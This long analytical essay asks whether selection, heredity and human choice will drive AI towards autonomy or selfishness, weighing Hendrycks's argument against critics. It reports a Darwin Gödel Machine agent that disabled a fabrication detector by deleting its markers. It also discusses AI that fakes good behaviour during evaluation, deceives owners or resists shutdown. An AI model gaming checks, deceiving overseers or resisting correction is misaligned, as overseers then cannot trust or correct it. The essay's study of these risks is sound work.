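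The economist Brian Arthur thinks that gradual modification can't explain some new technologies, because no series of small changes to a piston engine would have produced a jet engine. He argues that people create new technologies by combining existing ones, often to exploit a natural effect. The jet engine combined a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, all of which had earlier uses.

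Patent records suggest that combination is common. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) examined US patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes that patent examiners assign to the technologies responsible for an invention's novelty. Of these patents, 77% carried at least two codes. In the 19th century nearly half had only one, but that share has fallen to about 12%. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate. About 60% of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reused an existing combination.

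The figures probably understate how much inventors combine. The codes cover only what is new in an invention, and patent law splits large machines into parts, so an inventor can patent components of a jet engine but not the whole engine. Still, the finding fits Arthur's account well, because most inventions since the 19th century have rearranged parts from a slowly growing stock.

Patents are a poor record of how inventors search, so the small share of possible combinations that they cover is weak evidence that inventors have foresight. The patent office had about 161,000 technology codes, which make some 13 billion pairs and about 700 trillion sets of three. Inventors have patented a minute fraction of these, and many of the rest would be useless, like the "espresso-making toothbrushes" that Youn and colleagues mention. But patents record only ideas that somebody thought worth the cost of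 an application. They omit earlier failures, so a thousand blind attempts and one inspired guess can lead to the same patent.

Combination does not in principle require foresight. In 2006 Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak wrote a program that wired simple logic circuits together at random. Whenever a new circuit met a need on a list, the program kept it and could use it as a part in later circuits. It eventually produced complicated circuits, including one that adds eight-digit binary numbers. It succeeded only because the list also included simpler needs, so the program kept the intermediate circuits that met them.

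Better evidence about foresight comes from Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson, who studied about 17,000 US patents granted in May and June 1990. They measured each invention's usefulness by later citations, and estimated how strongly its components interacted from how readily inventors had combined those components with others in the past. The most useful inventions had an intermediate amount of interaction. Their second analysis, published in 2004, found that inventors who drew on scientific papers did better mainly when their components interacted strongly. Basnet and Magee cite this as evidence that understanding helps inventors search. The evidence is indirect, since citations are a rough measure of usefulness and the inventors who read scientific papers may have been more able in other ways. But the pattern makes sense, because an inventor can improve parts one at a time by trial and error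 if they hardly affect one another, and this fails more often when every change disturbs everything else, which makes theory more useful.

In 2014 the biologist Andreas Wagner and the writer William Rosen listed nine features that innovation in biology and technology share, including trial and error, the independent origin of similar solutions, and bursts of change separated by quiet periods. They proposed that both processes explore a vast space of possible designs, which helps to explain these features. Casals, Eldredge and colleagues also find tinkering, convergence and contingency in both, but they think essential differences make the two kinds of evolution quite distinct.

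Wagner's work on proteins shows why blind search can succeed in such a space. All proteins consist of the same few building blocks joined by the same kind of bond, so exchanging one block for another still yields a protein, and often one that does the same job. A population can therefore accumulate changes while its proteins keep working, until something new and useful is only one change away. The parts of most machines don't connect in a standard way, so replacing a gearbox with a randomly chosen pump would leave a machine that doesn't work. Digital circuits are more like proteins, because their parts connect in standard ways and many different circuits compute the same function.

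Software resembles circuits in that programmers can connect a language model to a search engine or a calendar through a standard interface without redesigning the model or the tool. But changing one random character in a program usually breaks it. Automated search through programs therefore works much better if the proposed changes make sense.

### Does selection need random variation?

Theorists of culture disagree about whether selection can still explain what inventors produce if inventors have partial foresight. In 2008 Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson listed five misunderstandings about cultural evolution, including the belief that selection matters only if variation is random. They argued that selection needs variation and acts on it whatever its source. If hunters deliberately improve their arrows, and novices then copy the hunter who brings home the most meat, both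 the deliberate changes and the copying make the arrows better.

The psychologist Liane Gabora replied in *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) that selection is the wrong explanation when variation is strongly biased. Darwin's theory was needed to explain how organisms come to suit their surroundings even though nothing steers their mutations. She argues that human minds generate few possibilities but do so intelligently, so an account of cultural change should explain how they generate them.

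The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Suppose a team tries 1,000 changes blindly and testing finds the one that works. Testing then explains almost everything about the improved product. If an experienced engineer instead proposes two changes, either of which would have worked, testing explains very little. Selection occurs in both cases, as Henrich, Boyd and Richerson insist, but Gabora is right that it explains much less in the engineer's case. Godfrey-Smith accepts both points.

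A change can be directed towards one trait and blind with respect to another, which both sides of the dispute tend to overlook. When a developer trains a model on more programming problems, the change is directed towards solving them. It may also make the model more or less honest about its mistakes, an effect nobody chose. Godfrey-Smith describes the general case, in which two traits are heritable and individuals with more of one also happen to have more of the other. If only the first trait helps them reproduce, both will become more common, although selection acts only on the first.

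Engineers who build an agent that can book a flight without asking are aiming at autonomy. Deliberate design explains most of that trait, and competition mainly explains why their employer wanted it. Gabora's objection is therefore strong against any account in which autonomy evolves without its makers intending it. The objection is weaker against the prediction of selfishness, because hardly any developer tries to build a system that resists its owner. If selfishness appears, it will probably be a side effect, and developers may be nearly as blind about side effects as Campbell supposed.

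However, blind variation alone does not make selfishness likely. An unplanned change could make a system easier or harder to correct. Hendrycks also needs to claim that selfish traits tend to accompany whatever tests and customers reward.

### Programs that propose their own changes

These questions also arise in AI development. In two systems from 2025, a language model proposes changes to computer programs, and an automatic test helps determine which versions survive.

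A person gives Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve a starting program and an evaluator, a test that scores any version of that program. A language model reads some earlier versions and their scores, then proposes a change. The evaluator scores the result, and a database keeps promising versions for later rounds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method derived from a 1969 discovery. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

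The variation here is strongly directed, since the model has learned from a great deal of human code which changes are likely to help. But selection also matters. The results were worse when the researchers had the model work repeatedly from the same starting program instead of building on its earlier successes. AlphaEvolve thus supports Henrich, Boyd and Richerson on the main point, that intelligent proposals and selection can each add something the other lacks.

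The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, applies a similar method to an AI agent that writes software. It keeps an archive of versions of the agent and in each round picks one as a parent, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. A language model reads the records of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement, and the parent rewrites its own code to include it. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Only the code around the underlying language model changed, such as the tools for editing files.

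The researchers noticed that agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they hadn't run. They had the system try to reduce these fabrications, and scored versions with code that checked the agent's output for certain markers. One descendant scored well by removing the markers, against its instructions, which disabled the detector without solving the problem.

This is one incident in a closed test environment, and the researchers caught it by reading the record of changes. Still, it is a clear example of variation directed towards a score and away from what the people who chose the score wanted. A random mutation would have been very unlikely to remove exactly the right lines of code. Intelligent variation can therefore make this kind of failure more likely. The simple contrast between blind evolution and foresighted design leaves out this possibility, because foresight helps only if whoever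 has it wants the safe result.

### When redesign opposes selection

Foresight can also work against selection by biasing variation in one direction. Godfrey-Smith gives a set of conditions that are together sufficient for a trait to evolve by natural selection, including that the variation is heritable and "inherited without directional bias". Hendrycks adopts these conditions in an appendix but words this one as "retained without developmental bias". Technology routinely violates it. For example, a manufacturer that makes each model of car a little safer than the last imposes a directional bias.

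The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so violating one need not stop selection. A biased population can still evolve, and the bias may even act in the same direction as selection. But the trait that selection favours is no longer guaranteed to become more common. If developers can bias what they pass on, both the direction of change and the intensity of selection are in question.

How strong would the bias have to be? Suppose that in every generation agents keep the 1.5-fold copying advantage over tools from the earlier example, and that developers then redesign a fraction m of the agents' copies into tools. If p is the share of agents before all this and p′ the share afterwards, then

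p′ = 1.5 × (1 − m) × p / (1 + 0.5p)

The numerator is the number of agents that remain after redesign, and the denominator is the number of all copies, both per member of the original population. The share stops changing when 1 + 0.5p equals 1.5 × (1 − m), which gives p = 1 − 3m.

| Fraction of agents redesigned each generation (m) | Share at which agents settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 70% |
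| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| One third or more | 0% |

These balances are stable. With m at 0.2, a share of agents that starts at 90% falls to 74% after one generation and 65% after two, and a share that starts at 10% slowly rises. Population geneticists know the mirror image of this result, in which a harmful gene persists because mutation produces it as fast as selection removes it.

More generally, if agents are copied w times as often as tools, they die out once m reaches 1 − 1/w. Developers would have to redesign about one agent in 11 to offset a 10% advantage, half to offset a twofold advantage, and nine in ten to offset a tenfold advantage. Deliberate restraint can therefore overcome a competitive advantage without abolishing competition, but it has to continue, because the remaining agents will spread again if developers relax once agents have become rare.

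The most doubtful assumption is that everyone takes part. Suppose that 1% of deployments belong to developers who use only agents and never redesign them, while 99% stay at the balance of 40%. The unrestrained group grows by a factor of 1.5 in each generation and the restrained group by only 1.2. After 21 generations, the unrestrained developers own more than half of all deployments. Hendrycks makes the same objection when he warns that others may still build agents that are more selfish and more successful. Restraint by most developers delays this outcome, for a time that depends on the size of the advantage and the length of a generation. For restraint to last, it would have to bind nearly everyone, or the holdouts would have to lose their advantage, for example through fines or customers' distrust.

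The calculation also assumes that nobody turns tools into agents. If developers convert 5% of tools in each generation, agents settle at about 27% when m is one third, instead of dying out. This case is more realistic for AI, since a developer can turn a tool into an agent by adding a few lines of code.

Finally, developers can redesign only what they notice. The same arithmetic applies if the favoured trait is deceiving the owner and the comparison is with honest systems instead of tools. Developers would have far more reason to remove deception than autonomy, which customers pay for. But if deception made a system 1.5 times as likely to be copied, developers would have to find and correct it in at least a third of the deceptive systems in every generation to keep it from spreading, and they would miss any system that had learned to remove the markers.

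## Heredity: what passes from one technology to the next

That calculation assumed that copies of a deceptive system are deceptive too, unless developers correct them. This is true of a program copied file by file. It is less certain for a model that a company trains from scratch or a product that a rival builds after studying the original. Selection can build up a trait over many generations only if each version resembles the last in that trait, and this resemblance can arise in several ways.

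### What there is to inherit

People make bicycles, which do not reproduce themselves, using information stored in several forms. A rival can measure a finished bicycle, and a factory can keep blueprints. Skilled workers have know-how that they may be unable to write down, but apprentices learn it by watching them. Software developers copy code. AI developers also copy weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine how a model behaves.

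Some of these forms last better than others. Know-how can be lost when a workshop closes, while a drawing can still be usable after a century in a drawer. Around 1900, almost all makers of the cornet, a compact relative of the trumpet, dropped its "shepherd's crook" design. Later makers revived it from surviving instruments and documents, whereas extinct animals don't come back this way. Code and weights last best, because a computer can copy them exactly at almost no cost. But even exact copying preserves a trait only if the copied part contains it. If a company reuses a model's training recipe but not its weights, the new model will only be similar to the old one.

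Animal breeders use a simple formula for the effect of this similarity:

R = h² × S

- S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average in some trait.
- h², the heritability, is the share of that excess that reappears in their offspring.
- R is the resulting change in the average.

Suppose AI systems complete 50 steps on average before a person checks them, and developers base the next generation on systems that complete 70. The next generation will average 68 steps if heritability is 0.9, but only 52 if it is 0.1.

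Early gains also have to last while later ones accumulate. A trait with a 90% chance of surviving each round of copying has a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds. If the chance per round is 50%, the chance of surviving ten falls to about one in a thousand. Eyes could evolve through a long series of small improvements only because heredity preserved the early ones.

Hendrycks sets a much weaker condition. He says inheritance is assured as long as developers copy earlier systems, learn from them or are influenced by them in any way, because the Price equation does not require copying. He adds that rapid progress doesn't prevent inheritance, since each version still resembles the one just before it. He is right that any resemblance gives selection some effect. But heritabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 both meet his condition, and the same competition would change the average 90 times as much at 0.9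 as at 0.01.

### Borrowing between lines

Engineers also copy from products outside their own line, which biologists would call horizontal transmission. Suppose ten firms have equal shares of a market, and one adds a feature that makes its product spread 1.5 times as fast as the others. After one generation, that product's share has grown from 10% to about 14%. If the other nine firms then copy the feature, the first firm loses its advantage, but every product now has the feature. In the Price equation's terms, selection raised the feature's share by about four percentage points, and the other firms' redesign raised it by about 86.

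When firms borrow heavily from each other's products, selection on lines of products weakens. A firm that invents something useful gains no lasting advantage, because its rivals copy the invention. They can also copy a product's good traits without the bad ones. Both effects count against the prediction that selection will produce selfish AI.

But borrowing can also help harmful traits. A parasite that passes only from parent to offspring can't spread unless its host reproduces, so doing the host much damage limits its own spread. A parasite that jumps between unrelated hosts can badly harm each one and still spread. A harmful software component might likewise outlast the products it damages if it moved easily from one to another. For now, an engineer usually decides what to borrow, which gives some protection, but only against faults the engineer can see.

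### Forms that people rebuild

Versions of a thing can resemble each other even if nobody copies closely. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that many cultural forms are stable because people's minds reconstruct them in similar ways, which he calls cultural attraction. If each person in a chain glances at the previous person's drawing and then redraws it, a meaningless scribble soon changes beyond recognition, but a five-pointed star survives because anyone who recognises a star already knows how to draw one. Even if one person draws the star badly, the next will often draw it well. Crafa (2015), in *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, mentions a similar contrast in human language, where people can pass on a word's sound only by copying it but have to reconstruct its meaning.

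Attraction weakens the link between how common a trait becomes and how well its earlier bearers did. A team that wants software to book flights will probably connect a model to a booking site, whether or not earlier agents sold well. If so, withdrawing every agent now on the market would delay the next one only by the time it takes to build.

The instrumental convergence thesis has the same structure. It predicts that self-preservation will reappear in each new capable, goal-directed system, even if no earlier system passes it on. Selection among finished products has little influence on such a trait, but changing how people build the products could affect it a great deal.

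### Family trees of artefacts

Researchers can partly measure how much technologies inherit within lines. They list each artefact's features, and a program searches for the branching history that best explains which artefacts share which features. If makers mostly learn within a line, one tree fits nearly all the features. If they borrow heavily, different features fit different trees, and a network that allows several parents fits better. Gray, Greenhill and Ross point out that these methods don't require culture to consist of gene-like units, but warn that cultural evolution is often far from tree-like. In simulations with moderate borrowing, programs still recovered the right branches but tended to date the splits too recently.

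Manuscripts are among the closest cultural parallels to genes. Scribes introduced errors that later scribes copied, and Howe and Windram (2011) note in *Phylomemetics* that biologists' programs can directly reconstruct a text's copying history.

Hand looms also form a good tree. In *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, Buckley, Kopp and colleagues (2025) recorded which of 216 features each of 29 looms had. The looms came from the Kra-Dai peoples of southern China and Southeast Asia, whose weavers learn mainly from their mothers or aunts. They fell into clearly nested groups, but this structure came mostly from the frames, whose basic features changed slowly. Weavers can detach the devices that make patterns and move them to other looms. When the researchers used only patterning features, most of the groups became uncertain, partly because weavers exchange these features more freely and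 partly because some looms lack them.

Cornets are much less tree-like. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, who collects them, first arranged 36 cornets in a tree using 17 features, but the result looked more like a bush, with the same innovations appearing on many branches in a short time. In 2007 he and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets. They computed two trees and a network from the same data, added the network's sideways links to one tree, and removed any links that no feature in the other analysis supported. *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about such networks, doubts that anyone else could repeat the procedure.

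The borrowing is well documented. Around 1855 the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the cornet's bell to the left of the valves, which gave the player a better grip. Makers then made the same change to the cheaper cornets they still produced with an older type of valve. The feature thus spread to a line of cornets that had already branched off when it was invented, which doesn't happen in a family tree.

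In *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, Valverde and Solé report that their method recovers the main classes of programming language. According to Crafa, they took 347 languages from 1952 to 2010 and used Wikipedia's lists of which languages had influenced which. They built a tree by connecting each language to its most influential parent, and recorded the remaining influences as horizontal links. The tree has two main branches, one much larger than the other. These match the known families of imperative languages, in which a program is a sequence of commands, and functional languages, in which a program is a set of mathematical functions.

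This tree is weak evidence that the history was tree-like, because the method allows each language only one parent. Crafa describes the full set of influences as tangled. Object-oriented programming, a style that packages data with the operations on it, appears on many branches, and Valverde and Solé read this as convergent evolution. Crafa replies that the apparent convergence comes from starting with a tree, since designers deliberately mix styles from several families.

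In *Dominant Design Prediction with Phylogenetic Networks*, He, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe each Chinese mobile phone by the technologies it contains. The usual method links a phone only to the most similar phone of the year before. They argue that this misses technologies that came from less similar predecessors, so they link every phone to all the phones of the following year. They aim to forecast which new technologies will appear in more than half of new phones, a process that took about three years on average. A network that includes every possible link can't show how much borrowing took place, so the study provides little evidence about how tree-like the history of phones was.

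The contrast between looms and cornets is more informative, and probably depends largely on who could learn from whom. A weaver learned about her loom from her family, whereas a cornet maker could buy a rival's instrument and copy it once any patent had expired. Like cornet makers, AI companies can copy what they observe in a rival's product, but they can't copy weights that the rival keeps secret, as many leading companies do.

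### Family trees of AI models

Other developers publish their weights, and many record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to draw family trees for models on Hugging Face, a public library that then held 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had a family of 147 models over five generations. Eighteen were direct children of the original, and only two of those had descendants.

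To compare related models, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's catalogue entry, which lists details such as licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They counted two models as similar if their entries shared many terms, and gave rare terms more weight. They compared only fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further, and left out compressed versions and "merges", which have two or more parents.

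Members of the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and the likeness declined with the number of generations between them. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child kept a random 90% of its parent's traits, two siblings would share only about 81% of them. Siblings can be more alike only if developers tend to make the same changes, so variation here is strongly directed. Some of the likeness may come from record-keeping, since siblings all carry a tag naming their parent, which the parent itself lacks. Individual traits also drifted in consistent directions, however:

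| Trait | Usual direction of change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive terms to permissive ones, or to "copyleft" terms that require derivatives to stay open |
| Languages | From many to a few, and towards English |
| Task | From extracting features of the data, to generating or translating text, to classification |
| Documentation | About half as long, and more often generated automatically |

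The licence changed in 15% of steps from parent to child, and the task in 23%. At those rates, a licence would last about seven generations on average and a task about four. Few models are that many generations from an original model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of Hugging Face, found that models two or more rounds of adaptation from their origin accounted for 7% of downloads. Selection has therefore had few generations in which to accumulate traits within lines of fine-tuned models.

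Laufer and colleagues attribute the trends to environmental pressures, such as demand for products in English. In the Price equation, though, a change between parent and child belongs to the redesign part. Selection would show in which models have the most descendants. Licences suggest that selection by users can work against developers' changes. Developers tend to loosen licences, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with the most open licences account for a declining share of downloads, while those with rules about acceptable use are gaining. Downloads are not a direct count of descendants, however.

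Catalogue entries reveal little about behaviour. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, compared models by what they write. They chose 128 openings, such as the first part of a line from a mathematical solution, and had each model continue each opening 32 times. They then recorded the first four characters of every continuation. In their analogy an opening is a gene, and a continuation is an allele, one of the variants that a gene can have. The similarity of two models is

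S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

Here P₁(a|g) is how often the first model follows opening g with continuation a, P₂(a|g) is how often the second model does, and each sum covers all openings and continuations. S is 1 if P₁ and P₂ are always equal, and 0 if the two models never continue an opening the same way. A standard program then builds a tree from the distance −log S.

The method recovered the correct tree for five models of the Mistral family whose relationships their developers had disclosed. It found the right branches but put the root in the wrong place when the openings were taken from computer code. It also sorted most of 111 open and 45 closed models into their known families. But similar output does not prove descent. The method placed the OPT and Pythia models close to one of the Falcon models, and all of them were trained on versions of the same large collection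 of web pages.

If models inherited their faults, closely related models should make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested whether PhyloLM's distance between two models predicts how often they give the same wrong answer. For 30 models on ten benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.017, indistinguishable from zero. However, the test used chat interfaces, which distort the method by adding text to the prompt, as Yax and colleagues had warned. The result is therefore only weak evidence against inherited faults.

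Distillation makes descent even harder to trace. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so companies can inherit from competitors who would never share them. In 2023 researchers at Stanford made a model called Alpaca by training Meta's Llama on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. Alpaca got much of its manner from the OpenAI model, but a tree of fine-tuned models would show only its descent from Llama.

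Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody sees in the outputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model picked up its teacher's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the teacher had generated, which never mentioned owls. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. If that holds generally, hidden traits will pass less easily between companies than within them. However, a teacher's plausible falsehoods appear in its output, so any student can learn them if the developer doesn't recognise them as false.

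### Where agency is stored

Whether agency is heritable depends on how much of it lies in the model's weights, how much in the surrounding software and how much in the permissions a customer grants. Suppose a bank lets a model pay invoices, while a hospital lets an identical copy only draft letters. If all differences in autonomy came from permissions like these, the heritability of autonomy through the weights would be zero.

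A model's ability to plan and any tendency to keep trying when a method fails lie largely in its weights. A fine-tuned version inherits both, whether or not the developers want them, unless the further training changes them. A new model trained from scratch inherits only data and methods. The tendency to keep trying will return if the training rewards it again, and that recurrence is closer to Sperber's attraction than to copying.

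The software around a model calls it repeatedly, gives it tools and stores its notes. Rewriting this software was enough to make the Darwin Gödel Machine much better at programming. Developers can attach the software to another model, much as weavers move a patterning device to another loom, so it can spread between lines of models with no recent common ancestor.

Permissions are set separately from the weights and the code. In Hendrycks's story, users supply the goals, the constraints and the access to bank accounts, so much of the variation arises after the sale. Each customer can decide afresh, but many will start from a supplier's default settings or copy another firm's. When a company replaces one model with another, it may also give the new model the old one's passwords. Autonomy can persist in an organisation this way even if the successive models are unrelated.

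Competition can therefore spread autonomy without any heritable change in the models, and customers can withdraw that autonomy by changing the permissions. But a disposition to resist replacement would probably have to lie in the weights and survive or reappear each time a company trains a new model. Neither the Hugging Face trees nor PhyloLM measures whether that happens. If training does keep recreating the disposition, developers will have to change the training as well as discard the models that display it.

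## Selection by human choice, and copying without it

A developer who discards a model because it resists replacement is doing what animal breeders do. Boudry and Friederich recount that Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders to show readers what choosing parents can achieve, before asking them to believe that nature does the same without anyone choosing. He described two kinds of human selection before he turned to natural selection. The first was methodical selection, in which a breeder has a trait in mind and mates the animals that show it. The second was unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they value but have no plan to change the breed. For example, a hunter who always keeps the pups of his best dog will end up with different dogs.

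People select AI both methodically and unconsciously. A company that tests 20 versions of a model for honesty and releases the most honest one is selecting methodically. Customers who switch to whichever assistant they find most pleasant are selecting unconsciously, because none of them is trying to shape future assistants. Natural selection in Darwin's sense would require AI systems that multiply without anyone deciding to copy them.

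### What breeders can select for

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He defines it by Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding meets. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from animals that evolved by blind selection rather than breeding. Lions kill the cubs of rival males, cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young, and a parasitic fluke drives ants to the tops of grass blades, where grazing animals eat them. Breeders of many kinds of dog have instead favoured meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding.

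The objection succeeds. Cuckoos and cocker spaniels both meet the definition, so showing that AI meets it doesn't help predict which of the two AI will resemble. To predict selfishness, Hendrycks has to show that the people who choose AI systems will choose selfish ones, fail to notice them, or stop choosing.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, but they caution that such a population can still be dangerous. An armed force that keeps copying its most lethal AI has domesticated it. Breeders produced the American Bully XL, a dog that sometimes attacks its own owner. Controlling reproduction also doesn't guarantee the intended result. Plant breeders who knew nothing of genes occasionally got poisonous potatoes because crossing had reactivated a dormant gene.

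Their argument also doesn't weaken the case that selection favors autonomous AI. Shepherds bred guardian dogs to protect a flock overnight without supervision, and a dog that waited for commands would have been useless. Customers who want an AI to finish a job while they sleep have the same reason to choose one that doesn't stop to ask. Human choice can therefore produce very autonomous AI because customers want it, but it would also tend to remove systems that turn on their owners.

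Unconscious selection complicates this picture, because people sometimes like traits that make a system hard to get rid of. Hendrycks points out that some users would protect an AI that said "ouch!" or begged them not to turn it off, whether or not it felt anything. They might also grow attached to one that was funny or charming, or that imitated a dead relative, and protest if its maker tried to withdraw it. The assistants that people refused to give up would last, even though no user had set out to breed an AI that resists shutdown. This requires only that people respond to each system as they meet it, as the hunter responds to his best dog, with no blind selection involved.

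### Choosing under competition

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix to his paper, arguing mainly that the people choosing an AI seldom choose freely. Managers adopt the AI that keeps their firm competitive, even if they think another is safer. He concludes that breeding AI to be competitive can easily be described as natural selection, and that nearly all commercial AI development already works this way.

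He has other reasons to doubt artificial selection. An agent that understands its situation may behave well while people are deciding whether to keep it and badly afterwards. People may also come to depend on a system before they discover its faults. He compares this with the internet, which nobody can now shut down and rebuild on a more secure design. Developers who select against selfishness may also lose out to those who don't, as the calculation about restraint showed for a group that began with only 1% of deployments.

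Hendrycks is right that competition narrows people's choices, but it doesn't push them toward every kind of harmful AI. A retailer under pressure might well choose an AI that quietly fixes prices with its rivals' systems, because customers bear the cost. The same pressure gives the retailer good reason to get rid of an AI that diverts the company's own money. Competition among the people choosing AI systems therefore supports his premise that AI will have weak side-constraints against harming outsiders. It works against his premise that AI will deceive its owners and resist shutdown, except where the owners can't see what the system is doing.

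Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument about an agent hiding its nature during selection is nearly circular. A system would conceal selfish motives only if it already had some, and the argument was supposed to explain where they came from. For the process to count as Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without its designers ever selecting against the trait. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. They accept that a deceptive AI could still cause a catastrophe in some other way, but say that natural selection would not then be the cause.

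In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had offered only verbal arguments when biology and economics are full of formal models. Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that people, at least for a while, will copy and recommend the AIs that please them. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since he wouldn't hire a ruthless employee himself. The second is that people can give AIs the kinds of contracts that economists study, in which an employer who can't watch a worker ties the worker's reward to results. If the worker doesn't mind risk, such a contract can in theory get the employer the best possible outcome. If the worker dislikes risk, it will shirk somewhat, but an AI that shirked altogether would attract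 no further investment.

The assumption about contracts is the weaker of the two. A contract works only if the worker wants the reward, and it isn't clear what an AI would want that its owner could give or withhold. A contract also rewards only the results the employer can measure, so it doesn't control methods the employer can't see.

The assumption about pleasing people fits easily into the Price equation. Suppose that people decide how often to copy each AI system by looking at how useful it is and how controllable it is, where a controllable system accepts correction and replacement. Measure both traits in standard deviations. Let the number of copies rise by b for each unit of usefulness and by k for each unit of controllability, and let r be the correlation between the two traits. The selection part of the equation is then

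change in average controllability = (b × r + k) / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies, as before. The first term is the side effect of choosing useful systems, and k is the effect of choosing controllable ones.

If usefulness and controllability are unrelated, r is zero, and even a slight preference for controllable systems makes systems more controllable. If r is −0.3, more useful systems tend to be somewhat harder to control, and controllability falls if buyers give it less than 30% as much weight as usefulness (k < 0.3b). The formula covers only selection, and developers can add to its effect or offset it by redesigning systems.

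Cowen, in his point about pleasing assistants, is in effect claiming that k is large, while Hendrycks, in his point about competition, is in effect claiming that k is small. Neither estimates r. If r were positive, because customers can't get much use out of a system that ignores corrections, competition for useful AI would make AI more controllable even if nobody was trying to do so.

### Many breeders

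In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS of "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry welcomed the distinction as nearly the same as his own between domestication and ferality. But he disputed how close AI has come to the ecosystem scenario, both in that essay and in a later letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*.

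Part of the disagreement is about how to classify existing methods. Müller's group thought the Darwin Gödel Machine was moving towards an ecosystem, while Boudry counts it as breeding because people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have descendants. He seems right about that system, since its agents could multiply only by scoring well on those benchmarks.

Müller's group also objected that the comparison with breeding assumes central control. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions spread. The group thought this looked more like ecology than breeding. A company may select for docility, but a platform that builds on its model may then select for engagement, and a criminal may select for skill at attack.

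Boudry replies that selection isn't blind just because many people do the choosing. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each following their own preferences, produced the crops and dogs of the Middle Ages without any central programme. People bred dogs in many different directions, and he argues that such varied preferences make it less likely that AI will converge on a single selfish type. If a platform breeds addictive AI, the harm comes from the platform's pursuit of profit, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible.

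This answers the charge of blindness, but it doesn't restore the protection domestication was supposed to give. A village can keep its dogs gentle by stopping vicious ones from breeding, but if the next village lets them breed, the vicious line survives and strays will carry it back. One tolerant selector is enough to keep a trait in existence, though it takes many to make it common. Variety among selectors also protects only where their preferences differ. Buyers of AI disagree about tone, price and politics, but nearly all want it to be more capable, so their choices together select for capability.

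Researchers also dispute who benefits from breeding. Müller's group asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry and Friederich had already considered a gentler example, the cocker spaniel. They wrote that saying a spaniel's genes manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears explains nothing, because everyone knows that people like floppy ears. Boudry gives the same answer about cannabis, and it is fair as a point about explanation. But a smoker who wants to quit and can't is in a different position from a spaniel's owner, and that difference matters for predicting harm from AI, even if cannabis and spaniels both count as domesticated.

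### Breeding for intelligence

The most serious objection from Müller's group is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. Farmers selected for the colour of fur, the taste of milk and the size of corn stalks, none of which affected the farmers' ability to control the next generation. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes the expected result as AI that is more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

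In the model above, the claim is that r is about zero for farm animals and negative for AI. This contrast is too simple, because breeders selected directly for controllability as well as for milk and wool. An aggressive bull or a dog that bit children was unlikely to father many young, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research itself says that thousands of years of breeding made animals more controllable. AI developers can also select directly for controllability.

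Boudry's counterexample is chess. Programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and programs that beat every grandmaster are no harder to switch off than the early ones were. In his view, an intelligent system would wish to dominate only if someone programmed that wish or thousands of generations of blind selection produced it.

Chess programs show that great skill can exist without resistance to control, but their skill extends only to the chessboard. A program that understands nothing about computers, companies or people cannot deceive an operator, however well it plays. Müller's group worry about general ability, which includes the ability to work out what a tester is looking for. Greater ability can make a system harder to control even if its motives stay the same, because its mistakes become harder to detect and its plans harder to follow.

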